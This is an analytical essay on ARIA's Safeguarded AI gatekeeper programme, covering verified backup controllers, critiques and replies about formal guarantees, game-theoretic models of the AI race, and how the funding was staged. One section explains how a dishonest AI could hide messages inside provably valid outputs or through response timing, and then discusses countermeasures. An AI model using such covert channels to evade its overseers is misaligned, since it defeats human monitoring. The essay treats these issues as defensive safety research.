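The plan therefore included protection after deployment. One method that Dalrymple cited, the *black-box simplex architecture*, pairs an advanced main controller with a simpler backup designed only to keep the system safe. Before each action, a verifier checks that the backup could still recover afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check showed that it can recover.

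In the battery example, the main controller might be a large neural network that sells stored electricity when prices are high. The backup is the controller described above, which buys power until the battery is full. Its certificate proves that the risk is acceptable when the battery holds at least 14 blocks, so the monitor allows a sale only if at least 14 blocks will certainly be left. Above that level, the main controller can make any trades, good or bad. Nobody has to prove anything about it, which makes the approach attractive for AI systems that are too large to verify.

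But each recovery uses up some of the permitted risk. If the monitor takes over at 14 blocks, one recovery has a proven risk of at most 1 in 16,384, and two have at most 1 in 8,192, which is over the limit. If it takes over at 17 blocks, the limit allows 13 recoveries, but the main controller has less electricity to sell. A guarantee like this therefore needs a stated duration. Dalrymple asked for guarantees over limited periods, and he and his colleagues suggested that a system shut down or switch to a safe mode at the end of each period unless it passes verification again.

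A monitor also looks for signs that the world model is wrong. If the model predicts that the charge will rise in at least 70% of minutes, but it has risen in only 50 of the last 100, something has almost certainly changed. The backup should then take over, because switching off the controller may be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. Monitoring works well for gradual changes but much less well for sudden ones. A battery with 14 blocks can run out in 14 minutes, long before a monitor has collected 100 minutes of data. The backup also needs its own model, and if that model contains the same mistake, the backup's guarantee fails too. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggested that a self-driving car's backup should rely on weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

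### What did not yet exist in 2024

Several parts of this plan were available when the programme began. Small proof checkers existed, engineers routinely wrote specifications for automatic controllers, and researchers had published designs for switching to a backup. Most of the missing parts were abilities that AI did not yet have.

World modelling was the most demanding part. Dalrymple wanted AI assistants at or near human level that could turn an expert's knowledge into a formal model. The assistants also had to be fluent in a language that the tooling strand had not yet designed, so there were no examples to train them on. Language models could already write small models as computer programs, but making such models accurate was a major challenge.

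The proof search needed a similar advance. Dalrymple and colleagues described an AI that would translate the existing literature in mathematics and computer science into formal statements, try to prove them and learn from its successes. They wrote that early translation models had to improve before this could start, and thought a full solution might be possible "in the coming years". Even then, the AI would have to prove facts about neural networks controlling physical equipment, and the published successes were in small simulations.

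The third gap was the controller. ARIA wanted a general method for training AI systems that perform well and come with guarantees, and efficient ways to draw correct conclusions from a complex world model. In 2024 nobody had such a method for anything close to a national grid.

How soon the programme could pay off therefore depended heavily on general AI progress, which ARIA did not control. Faster progress would supply the missing abilities sooner, but it would also bring forward the dangers the gatekeeper was meant to prevent. It would speed up the human parts of the plan less, because experts would still have to audit the world models and the people affected would still have to agree on how much risk to accept.

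## Whether such guarantees are possible: objections and replies

Critics and supporters of guaranteed safe AI argued over its technical prospects mostly in online essays and the comments beneath them. Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs can establish little about the physical world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their framework, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann (2025) replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calling them the two most substantial critiques she knew of. She argued that the approach deserved serious investment, without claiming that it would definitely work.

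Hatfield-Dodds argued that nobody can reason mathematically about the billions of numbers inside a large AI model. Ammann largely agreed, but the approach doesn't need a proof about the model itself. As Steve Omohundro, another of the framework's seventeen authors, noted in a comment on her post, the gatekeeper only has to check the model's solution and the proof that comes with it. This answers the objection, but it means a large model can't control equipment directly unless something checks each of its actions or a verified backup stands by.

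### A proof about a model

Dickson compared the approach to the modelling structural engineers use to estimate how much load a bridge can take, but he thought supporters went far beyond this by hoping for strong proofs. He argued that any such proof concerns a simplified description of the world. For example, engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software of the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would run as designed, but no guarantee that the craft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software from running.

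Ammann accepted that the guarantee is about a model, but replied that a model can be incomplete and still true. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. This is the sound over-approximation described earlier, in which the model allows everything the real system can do. It also answers Dickson's worry that a proof would need detailed data about the starting state of the world, because the proof can cover a range of starting states.

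Her example of successful modelling is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and the hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough to beat most human players. But as Ammann noted, nobody had proved a limit on how far the springs could differ from real rubber. The robot therefore shows that a rough model can support good performance, but not that the model is sound, because a robot can misjudge one shot in fifty and still win.

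Ammann's second line of defence was the monitoring and backup described earlier. Hatfield-Dodds liked monitoring but commented that it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. We can put the two together in one formula:

risk of harm ≤ p + q × m

Here p is the proven limit, q is the chance that the model is wrong, and m is the chance that monitoring and backup then fail to prevent harm. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, q is 1% and m is 10%. The total is 0.11%, eleven times the proven limit, and nearly all of it comes from q and m. Engineers have to estimate those two numbers from experience, as they would for a bridge.

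Dickson and Ammann therefore disagree less than it seemed. Dickson believed that supporters were promising failure rates of 0%, and said that using formal models for rough estimates would be much more reasonable. Ammann rightly replied that a proof can establish an upper limit on the failure rate, such as 1%. But the model behind the proof could be wrong, and once that chance is included, the overall figure is an estimate that rests partly on a proof. Such an estimate doesn't give the assurance of a mathematical theorem, but it can still be very useful, since the proof removes one large source of error and forces people to write down their assumptions.

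People also have to be able to read those assumptions. Dalrymple's early plan relied on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory for reasoning about the worst case when nobody knows the odds. Kolly and Segerie reported that Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who teaches the theory, claimed only three people in the world fully understood the series of articles setting it out. Good software can hide much of the mathematics from an expert on power grids, but it would have to avoid hiding the mistakes the expert is there to catch.

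### Safe but useless

Engineers can always make a model sound by allowing for more possibilities, but then no useful controller may pass. A list of everything a person could physically do has this problem. Hatfield-Dodds considered the problem fatal. In his comments on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that people could build sound models tight enough to prove anything interesting.

A robot arm might need half a second to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second covers 0.75 metres in that time, so the arm can keep working until a person comes that close. But people can run, so a model that is sound for everyone has to allow for speeds of about 12.5 metres a second, slightly faster than the best sprinter on record. The arm must then stop whenever anyone is within 6.25 metres, which means it would hardly ever move on a busy factory floor.

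Engineers would solve this with a fence, so the model would only need to describe whether the fence and its gate work, rather than how fast people run. Omohundro similarly argued in his reply to the talk that people design systems so that they can be confident about them, and that every branch of engineering has found ways to simplify the world enough to make the calculations possible. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that make their circuits behave predictably.

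A robot factory is a harder case. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post imagined one that a superhuman AI had designed to be extraordinarily efficient, and doubted that anyone could prove it safe. The reviewer considered running such a factory about the minimum that AI systems would have to do to be useful under the plan. A fence protects workers from the machinery, but it doesn't stop a fire from releasing toxic smoke over a nearby town or control what the robots do after they leave the factory. Proving safety against those risks requires models of chemistry, weather and the robots' future owners, and each model has to be both sound and tight.

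The same reviewer endorsed another commenter's objection, and understood Dalrymple to require formal verification of everything on a computer. He might have to require this, because software can contain undiscovered flaws. Suppose the factory's controller can send messages over the internet, and one particular message would exploit such a flaw and let it take over a computer elsewhere. A world model in which computers behave as their manuals describe would then be unsound. Allowing for any message to make any computer do anything would make the model sound, but no controller that sends messages could pass verification. Avoiding both problems requires verifying the software on the receiving computers or cutting the controller off from them.

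Ammann gave a biological example of a bound that is loose but still useful. She suggested that one could guarantee a virus will not infect people without simulating a human body, by comparing every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells and modelling whether any pair could let the virus in. This check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too, but a screening service could accept that if experts reviewed the rejected cases. The check is sound only if the list of human proteins is complete and the model never misses a real interaction. Ammann also admitted that the wider defence system she had in mind was too hard for the technology of the time.

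Evidence since then suggests that usefulness remains a serious problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 review, covers 38 studies of formal methods for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. It reports that no current approach is at once sound, complete, scalable, connected to the real meaning of a task, and able to leave the agent useful. That doesn't show that the combination is impossible, and a controller for one fenced robot doesn't need to scale very far. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is too strong for environments that engineers can redesign around the proof, but nobody has yet answered it for systems that act in the open world.

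### Putting harm into symbols

Dalrymple hoped to avoid defining everything people value. In an example reported by Kolly and Segerie, someone who knows nothing about music can still protect a listener's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Dalrymple wanted similar limits to prevent a catastrophe, based on boundaries an AI must not cross, such as the one around a person's body. These limits would rule out deaths from violence or pandemics, but they would not let the AI cure cancer, because the disease is inside the boundary.

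Ammann defended the same strategy. Engineers can list the states a system must never enter and specify its performance separately. AI assistants can look for surprising cases that satisfy the written rules but people would hate. She also pointed out that most approaches to AI safety face a similar gap between what people want and what they manage to specify, and that outsiders can at least inspect a written specification.

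This works well for decibels and reasonably well for power cuts, but even there, translating ordinary language into formal rules is error-prone. The studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that AI translations usually follow the grammar of the formal language but often get the meaning wrong. Suppose a manager asks that nobody be in the room while a robot is moving, and the AI writes a grammatical rule that nobody may *enter* while the robot is moving. The robot could provably obey this rule and still injure someone who was already inside.

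Manipulation is a much harder case. Ammann included AI systems that might be able to "model and exploit human psychology" among those the approach was meant to contain. A sceptical commenter asked her how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. No numerical limit, like 80 decibels for noise, separates acceptable persuasion from manipulation. A good teacher and a skilled fraudster can both transform someone's beliefs, and the difference depends on whether the beliefs are true, what the listener would think on reflection, and what the speaker left out.

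Another commenter suggested limiting how much the AI can communicate. If people are safe from any message shorter than N bits, the specification only has to require that messages stay below that length. The approach is sound if N is small enough, but nobody knows a safe value, and even a single bit can do harm if it decides whether to launch a missile.

Omohundro's approach to dangerous DNA leaves it to people to define harm. In his comment, a biosafety board lists the sequences it judges safe, and a gatekeeper proves only that the synthesis machine will refuse everything else. This proof is much more feasible because "on the list" has an exact meaning. The quality of the protection then depends on the board, and the machine can't make anything new until the board approves it.

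Some researchers think formal methods can cover more of conversation. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a PLDI conference session held in June, included a talk on methods for certifying "catastrophic conversational risks" in chatbots, with guarantees that generalise better than ordinary tests. This could make testing considerably more reliable, but someone still has to decide which conversations count as catastrophic, which is easier when a chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon than when it subtly flatters a user for a month.

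Ammann herself recommended the approach for areas such as power grids and supply chains, but said it was a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters described these closed, well-understood areas when asked whether the approach was feasible, but AI in general when asked why it was important, though the two answers often came from different people. His complaint is fair when it comes to manipulation, where the only protection on offer is to keep a dangerous AI from talking freely to people. That restricts how the AI is used and involves no proof about human minds.

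### Guarantees that run out

Dickson thought guarantees about the physical world would hold only for short periods at best. Ammann agreed that nobody knew how long they could last, but said that even short ones could be valuable. The plan was to verify the system again before each new period.

The risks still add up, as they do across the stages of a task. A risk limit of 1 in 10,000 per day becomes about 3.6% over a year of daily renewals.

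Slow damage is a bigger difficulty. Suppose an AI manages a reservoir holding 100 days of water, with a daily guarantee that nobody will go without water that day. It could sell water to farmers far too quickly and still pass the check every morning until the reservoir was nearly empty. As with the battery, the solution is to require that each day also end with enough in reserve for a backup controller to take over. If engineers know that 30 days of water is always enough for the backup to recover, they can require at least that much every evening. Each day then starts from a safe level, so a chain of one-day proofs can protect the town as long as the model remains accurate.

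Ammann's reply relied on this kind of check. It is her most successful reply because it turns a long, difficult proof into many short ones, but it requires someone to know which states are recoverable. Hydrologists can identify these for a reservoir, but nobody knows how many months a government could rely on an AI adviser before it became unable to manage without it. Kolly and Segerie also reported that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, and warned that depending on such partial rules for decades could be risky.

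Experience with AI agents supports both sides. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes monitoring during operation as the most mature method and the only one with a demonstrated use in real products, but the guarantees from monitoring cover only the next step or few steps. One of the 38 studies it reviews tested agents that handle transactions and found that blocking most of their individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. A monitor could, for instance, strand a customer by stopping an agent after it has cancelled the old flight but before it has booked the new one.

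### What a valid proof can hide

An AI's output can be correctly proven to meet its specification and still contain a hidden message. Suppose an AI designs machine parts, and 1,024 different designs all meet the specification. The AI's choice of design can carry a 10-bit message to anyone who knows the code. A hundred such choices can carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text. A dishonest AI could use this technique, called steganography, to influence people or to pass instructions to another AI.

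Ammann's answer was to demand a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit. To make a design unique, engineers could ask for the cheapest one that meets the specification, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. But the AI would then have to prove that every cheaper design fails, which can be far harder than proving that one design works because the number of alternatives may be astronomical. Ammann suggested a compromise in which the AI's choice can convey more than one bit, but only up to a set limit.

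A commenter pointed out that the AI might also send information through the time or energy it takes to answer. Engineers can reduce this by releasing every answer on a fixed schedule. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, verified network equipment could provide a narrower guarantee, that an AI agent never uploads more than a set amount of data. This is realistic because the equipment only has to count the data, not understand it.

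These measures limit messages, but they don't reveal harms that the specification leaves out. The cheapest machine part that meets every written rule might still shed toxic dust, and a proof that it is the only such part would show that the AI had no choice about it, not that the part is safe.

Dickson raised the related problem of knowing whether a machine matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Ammann proposed tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic checks that tie a proof to a particular system. Cryptography can confirm that a computer is running the verified version of a program, but not that a factory made the chip according to its design, so inspectors would still have to examine the hardware and its supply chain.

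### Software, machines and people

These objections are all weakest for software. A program is a precise object, and a processor's manual defines what each instruction does, so the model differs little from the real thing. The proof of the seL4 microkernel covers about 10,000 lines of code. CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a processor can run), has a proof that it correctly translates a realistic part of the C language. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) notes that both proofs took a lot of work. For years, the work required was the main reason to doubt that proofs could cover ordinary software.

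That reason is now much weaker. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reported that the proofs ran to 180 million lines. Claude worked on the compiled code that the processor runs, so the proofs don't depend on a compiler having translated the source code correctly. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

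This greatly weakens the undiscovered-flaw objection. Verifying everything on a computer still includes verifying the operating system, the drivers and the chip. Proving that a program has some security properties also doesn't prove that it always does the right thing. But the obstacle now looks much more like a large amount of work for AI systems than a limit on what people can prove.

Specifications are harder to automate. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds of the formal-methods company Galois writes about their absence from ordinary software. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* notes that a proof about software connects the program to its specification, but not the specification to the world.

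Physical equipment is subject to friction, wear, weather and sensor faults. Engineers can measure these and leave safety margins, so useful guarantees seem achievable for machines in controlled surroundings, although the remaining risk has to be estimated. The May 2026 version of the plan, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, still includes quantitative guarantees for systems that control physical equipment among the programme's aims. Recent successes with software make proofs for such systems easier to produce, but they provide little evidence about whether the models are sound.

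On people and societies, Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds have the stronger argument. There is no agreed description of these systems to start from, and better AI provers don't change this, because a prover needs a statement to prove.

### A decisive test

Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware", a product people advertise but never deliver, and said he would love to see a demonstration, even if it meant losing a bet. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the framework was less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects that should test it, but accepted that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

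DARPA's verified software withstood attacks by experts who had direct, privileged access, which Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* notes is almost always enough for experienced hackers to break in. An equally convincing test for a physical system could use a section of a real electricity network or a working robot cell. The team would publish its world model, safety specification and proven limit before the trial. Sceptics would then choose the disturbances, within bounds that keep the public safe, and the controller would have to perform at least as well as the one it replaced.

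To confirm with 95% confidence that the risk is below the proven limit of 1 in 10,000 per day, operators would need to run the system for about 30,000 days without a failure, which is 82 years at one site or a month at 1,000 similar sites. A trial can test the world model much faster, because a sound model rules out certain events and any measurement could show that it is wrong. If it rules out the voltage at a substation falling by more than 5% in a second, a single fall of 6% in that time refutes it, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

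Hatfield-Dodds's claim that useful sound models are infeasible would be false for this kind of system if the model withstood months of such measurements and deliberate attempts to break it, and the controller still did its job well. He would be right about this kind of system if the team had to keep widening the model after each surprise until no useful controller could pass. Neither result on an electricity network would settle the question of manipulation, because testing that requires a specification nobody has written.

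## How long a wait for results the plan could tolerate

The gatekeeper plan required AI developers to hold back for years, and in the 2024 thesis Dalrymple estimated how much restraint they might accept. He argued that rivals could agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if the restrictions lasted less than 15 years and the rivals still got more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value during that time. The restrictions would end for everyone once such systems could defend humanity against rogue AI well enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

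Both conditions come from a small game-theoretic model in an appendix. Dalrymple published the model's formulas and one worked case. The limits on the wait and the accident risk given below are calculated from his formulas, and he did not publish them.

### The game

Two players, which could be companies or states, each choose once between using only AI with safety guarantees ("safe design") and racing to build unconstrained AI ("mainstream"). One of them wins the race, but a catastrophic accident may leave both with nothing.

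| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Accident risk if mainstream AI wins | 50% |
| Accident risk if safe design wins | 0.6% |
| Chance that a restrained player beats a racing one | 5% |
| Chance of winning when both choose the same strategy | 50% |
| Loser's share of the winner's payoff, if mainstream AI wins (β) | 10% |
| Loser's share of the winner's payoff, if safe design wins | 99% |
| Discount rate | 5.33% a year |

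The loser does well under safe design because Dalrymple imagined a multilateral project with shared benefits. The discount rate was the US central bank's interest rate when he wrote the thesis.

Winning with mainstream AI and no accident scores 1, and an accident scores 0. Winning with safe design and no accident scores α, the fraction of mainstream AI's value that survives the restricted period:

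α = α0(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

T is the length of the restricted period in years, and α0 is the share of unconstrained AI's value that players receive each year of that period. γ is the value today of £1 due in a year, which is 1/1.0533, or about 0.949. If AI produces a steady income for ever, γ^T is the share of its present value that arrives after year T. The first part of the formula then covers the reduced income during the wait, and the second covers the full income afterwards.

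Dalrymple's worked example uses T = 10 years and α0 = 16.9%, his guess at the true position after a successful programme. γ^10 is then 0.595, so the first ten years account for 0.405 of the total value. Players keep 16.9% of that, or 0.068, and all of the later 0.595, so α is about 0.66 and they lose about a third of the total value.

The expected payoffs to one player are:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
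|---|---|---|
| **Player restrains itself** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player races** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

When both hold back, each gets slightly less than α because of the 0.6% accident risk and the chance of losing. A player who races against a restrained rival wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, so they contribute 0.475. The other 5% of the time, the safe design wins and the racer gets most of that design's value, which adds 0.03.

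A player who holds back against a racer gets 0.03 from its rare wins and 0.05 from its small share when the racer wins without an accident. If both race, each is equally likely to get 1 or 0.1, and the accident risk halves the average to 0.28.

### Two stable outcomes

Holding back is better than racing if the rival also holds back (0.66 to 0.51), but racing is better if the rival races (0.28 to 0.08). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone: both hold back, or both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both would prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases hares catches nothing.

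In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and an agreement to hold back needs outside enforcement. Dalrymple rejects this common description of the AI race, as do others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that can race or pause, cites earlier work that calls the race a "trust dilemma" because mutual restraint is the only sound choice for rational states.

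In this game, even complete technical success would only make an agreement possible, because mutual racing would also remain stable. A player who holds back gains 0.15 if the other does too, but loses 0.19 if the other races. Holding back therefore makes sense only if each player is at least 57% confident that the other will do the same.

That figure uses Dalrymple's guess at the real position, but players act on what they believe. In a chart, Dalrymple placed the current perception at about 30 years of research and 3% of unconstrained AI's value. He expected a successful programme to shift this to about 13 years and 6%, still more pessimistic than his guess at the real position. At 13 years and 6%, each player's payoff is 0.53 if both hold back and 0.50 if it races while its rival holds back. So even if the programme met its target for changing perceptions, mutual restraint would be only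 just stable, and the confidence each side needs that the other will hold back would be higher, at 87%.

### The longest stable wait

A player who races against a restrained rival can expect roughly half of the full prize, because racing carries a 50% accident risk. Restraint is therefore stable as long as it preserves slightly more than half of the prize (α ≥ 0.505). At an interest rate of 5.33%, money due in about 13 years is worth half its face value today, so players would tolerate a wait of about 13 years even if they earned nothing from AI in the meantime. If they earned some income from it, they would tolerate a longer wait.

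| Share of AI's value during the wait (α0) | Longest wait at which restraint is stable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.1 years |
| 5% | 14.2 years |
| 16.9% | 17.4 years |
| 30% | 23.6 years |
| 50% | 87 years |

Dalrymple's two conditions are close to the edge of this range. At exactly 15 years and 5%, α is 0.486, and a player whose rival holds back would do slightly better by racing (0.50) than by also holding back (0.48). He asked for less than 15 years and more than 5%, so the discrepancy is small, but a wait of 15 years would require 8.6%.

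The 5% condition also matters very little, adding only about one year. Economic benefits make a large difference once restricted AI is worth a third or a half as much as unconstrained AI, a far larger share than Dalrymple expected.

With a 5% income, a wait of between 14 and 27 years turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Both players would still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each would be tempted to cheat. If the wait were longer than about 27 years, both would rather race. These limits are a problem for anyone who thinks AI safety is very hard. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a global halt on frontier AI until researchers can justify continuing, and warns that this might require decades of dedicated research. In Dalrymple's model, at his discount rate, rivals would not voluntarily wait that long.

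The discount rate affects the tolerable wait more than anything the programme could achieve. Dalrymple chose 5.33% to reflect how large investors value the future, but also tried 1% in a sensitivity test. At 1%, the longest stable wait with a 5% income is 74 years. At 10%, which might suit a company under pressure from its investors, it is less than eight years. The 15-year condition therefore largely reflects interest rates at the start of 2024. A government that cared about future generations could wait much longer than a company that had to raise money every year.

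### How dangerous racing has to look

Dalrymple called his 50% figure for accident risk "minimally confident", meaning that it is the guess with the smallest worst-case error. He did not estimate it from evidence. If the true risk is anywhere between 0% and 100%, a guess of 50% is wrong by at most 50 percentage points, and any other guess could be wrong by more.

This is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but he applied it to only one side. By the same reasoning, the accident risk of safe design would also be 50%, since nobody had built such a system, and restraint would then be unstable. By using 0.6%, he assumed that the technical programme works. In the worked case, though, restraint stays stable until that risk reaches about 24%, so the exact figure is not critical.

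The risk from racing is critical. In the worked case, with a wait of ten years, restraint stops being stable if players put the accident risk from racing below about 34%. At lower risks they will accept only much shorter waits:

| Accident risk from racing | Longest stable wait, α0 = 5% | Longest stable wait, α0 = 16.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.2 years | 17.4 years |
| 30% | 7.1 years | 8.4 years |
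| 20% | 4.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |

Few of the people who would have to sign an agreement have named a risk as high as 34%. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given figures of 10% or more, and other heads of AI companies have said only that the risk is above zero. In a note that Kolly and Segerie published in 2023, Dalrymple wrote that his argument would work only if decision-makers thought the chance of existential catastrophe was "nontrivial" even if they won the race. He was more optimistic than some that many of them already thought so. A 10% risk is nontrivial, but in his model it justifies a wait of only about two years.

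This makes the plan look weaker than it was, because a catastrophic accident scores 0 in the model, the same as an endless restricted period with no income from AI. Human extinction therefore counts as no worse than never benefiting from AI, which hardly anyone believes.

Suppose instead that an accident scores −1, making it as bad as winning is good, compared with a world without AI's benefits. At a 50% accident risk, racing against a restrained rival is worth almost nothing, and restraint with a 5% income is stable however long it lasts. In the worked case, the confidence each player needs in the other falls from 57% to 22%, though longer waits and lower incomes raise it again. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches a similar result with a simpler model, in which the alternative to racing is to build nothing. A 10% risk is enough to make a mutual pause stable if catastrophe is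 nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

The 34% threshold and the 14- and 17-year figures shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they depend on a discount rate and a scoring of catastrophe that real decision-makers may not share. Both changes make restraint easier to sustain, but neither removes the second equilibrium, because a player who expects the rival to race still does better by racing, even when an accident scores −1.

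### More players and other moves

An agreement to hold back is easiest with only two players. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, and a single racer is enough to spoil the agreement. The chance that all five hold back is 59%, barely more than the 57% needed in the worked case. With ten rivals it is 35%. A real agreement would have to include several American and Chinese companies as well as their governments.

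Players can also sabotage each other instead of just holding back or racing. Root (2026) modelled the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, beginning with a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation gave the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium was for each country to sabotage the other. Sabotage would be a particular problem for Dalrymple's plan, because a country that expects it has good reason to hide its AI work, which would keep rivals from becoming confident that it is holding back.

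The sacrifice is also harder to accept than a single number like α suggests. In the worked case, players give up 83% of AI's value every year for a decade, and at the minimum condition they give up 95%. A commenter on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* doubted that a "95% safety tax" would tempt anyone, and thought the plan would probably need worldwide enforcement to stop bad actors from relaxing the constraints.

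In theory a stag hunt needs no enforcement, since nobody gains by cheating once everyone trusts the agreement. But players in the model choose only once, while real governments would have to choose again after every election. The leaders who signed would bear most of the burden, and their successors would get most of the benefit.

Dalrymple's earlier plan seemed to require a shorter pause. Kolly and Segerie thought the main AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, or longer if the world model needed a lot of computing. They listed even this pause among the plan's main weaknesses. The restricted period in the 2024 model is about ten times as long, although players could use superhuman AI inside guaranteed systems during it.

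### The time before an agreement

T measures how long players hold back after they agree. Dalrymple's 15 years was an estimate of how long rivals would hold back, not a forecast that transformative AI was 15 years away. The model has no variable for when dangerous AI arrives.

In the model, income also starts immediately for a player who races, as if unconstrained AI were ready to use. If it were really five years away, players would give up no income by holding back for those five years, and the longest stable wait with a 5% income would rise from about 14 to 19 years from today. Players therefore give up more by holding back when AI timelines are shorter. They also have less time to reach an agreement, because mutual restraint is no longer possible once one player has built unconstrained AI.

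Other models do include time. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which developers who ignore safety avoid its costs and move faster. A careful developer has little time to respond to a rival who starts ignoring safety if the finish is close, but a longer race lets developers watch one another and make their own caution depend on what the others do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is closer to ARIA's problem. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. In one pattern of behaviour it studies, tied firms both pause if they are slightly above the safe level but race if they are far above it. A firm that is behind always races, and the leader pauses only after reaching a chosen margin above the safe level.

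The same paper finds that perpetual racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms' maximum speed. This is a problem for a plan that relied on research to bring about cooperation. Better tools raise the safe level, but the firms still have to coordinate. In the pattern above, two firms that are tied pause only if they haven't already gone too far beyond the safe level.

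Dalrymple did have dates in mind for reaching an agreement. The 2023 roadmap that Kolly and Segerie published, in an annex he largely wrote, assumed that everything would go as fast as possible:

| Stage | Target date |
|---|---|
| Academic experiments | Third quarter of 2023 |
| First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 |
| Joint commitment by AI companies to invest more in the approach | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 |
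| International consortium to build the system | Credibly under way by 2029, with planning from 2024 |

The roadmap describes the joint commitment as the critical step. It required respected people inside the companies who were already working on the approach, introductions to the chief executives, and a public position paper signed by "legendary names". The framework paper of May 2024, which Bengio co-signed, came fairly close to being that position paper. Dalrymple thought the consortium had to be under way by 2029, before holding back meant giving up much, so that people who wanted rapid AI progress would not experience it as a slowdown.

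The thesis does not say when the 15 years begin. If they run from its publication, they end in 2039, and a consortium founded in 2029 would have exactly the ten years of the worked case. If they run from the consortium's founding, they end in 2044. Either way, the plan could tolerate a long wait after an agreement but very little delay before one. ARIA's research was due to finish at the end of 2027, so the companies would have had about a year at best between the final demonstration and their deadline to commit.

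ARIA stopped relying on that agreement before the deadline. In the second thesis, from May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had "become less likely", and that the programme would instead focus on making society more resilient. By then, the roadmap's preferred date for the companies' commitment had passed, but its final date was more than a year and a half away.

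She did not explain this judgement in the thesis. For both of the programme's changes she referred readers to an interview with Dalrymple, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He discusses the speed of AI progress there and says the programme has to make an impact sooner because AI is expected to change society sooner, but he does not mention international agreement. Faster progress might well have made agreement less likely, because those who held back had more to lose and there was less time to negotiate. Political causes could have mattered just as much, and ARIA has not said which it had in mind.

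Without an agreement, the 15-year condition no longer applies. The research now has to reduce risk while developers continue to race, so the time available depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous. Unlike the old aim, the new one can bring benefits without trust between rivals. A power company that installs verified software is better protected even if no other company or country does the same. But the software has to be in place before the attack it is meant to stop.

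## How the funding was staged and what the early stages produced

ARIA planned to release the £59m in stages. Between April 2024 and June 2025 it opened six funding calls for five lines of work. Four of the five had a second stage that depended on a later decision or call, and the fifth had a break point after a year.

| Call | Date | Sum | Awards planned | What teams had to show before going further | What became of it |
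|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 11 April 2024 | Up to £3.5m | 10–16 | Progress on problems critical to a shared modelling language, and work that other teams could use | 22 projects, at least 11 of them still active in September 2026 |
| Early applications | 7 August 2024 | £5.4m | About 10 | Knowledge of users' needs, data, test problems and a credible route to deployment | Projects continued, but ARIA dropped the second stage in 2026 |
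| Social and institutional questions | 15 October 2024 | £3.4m | 2–6 | Work able to shape how people design and use the systems | Six teams funded |
| Proof infrastructure and interfaces | 11 February 2025 | £14.2m | 3–6 | After 12 months, a full set of software requirements and a few tested interfaces | ARIA kept this work and widened its scope |
| Machine learning, stage 1 | 2 April 2025 | £1m | Up to 5 | A complete proposal for stage 2 | "A handful" of teams funded |
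| Machine learning, stage 2 | 25 June 2025 | £18m | 1 | Technical milestones agreed with ARIA | Cancelled in November 2025 |

Together the six calls offered £45.5m. ARIA also planned to spend £1.9m on a second year of theory, £1m on studying how the finished systems would affect society, and a further sum on a second applications stage. ARIA's applications call lists that sum as £8.4m in its summary and £8.2m in its main text. The total is about £57m, so by mid-2025 ARIA had plans for nearly the whole budget.

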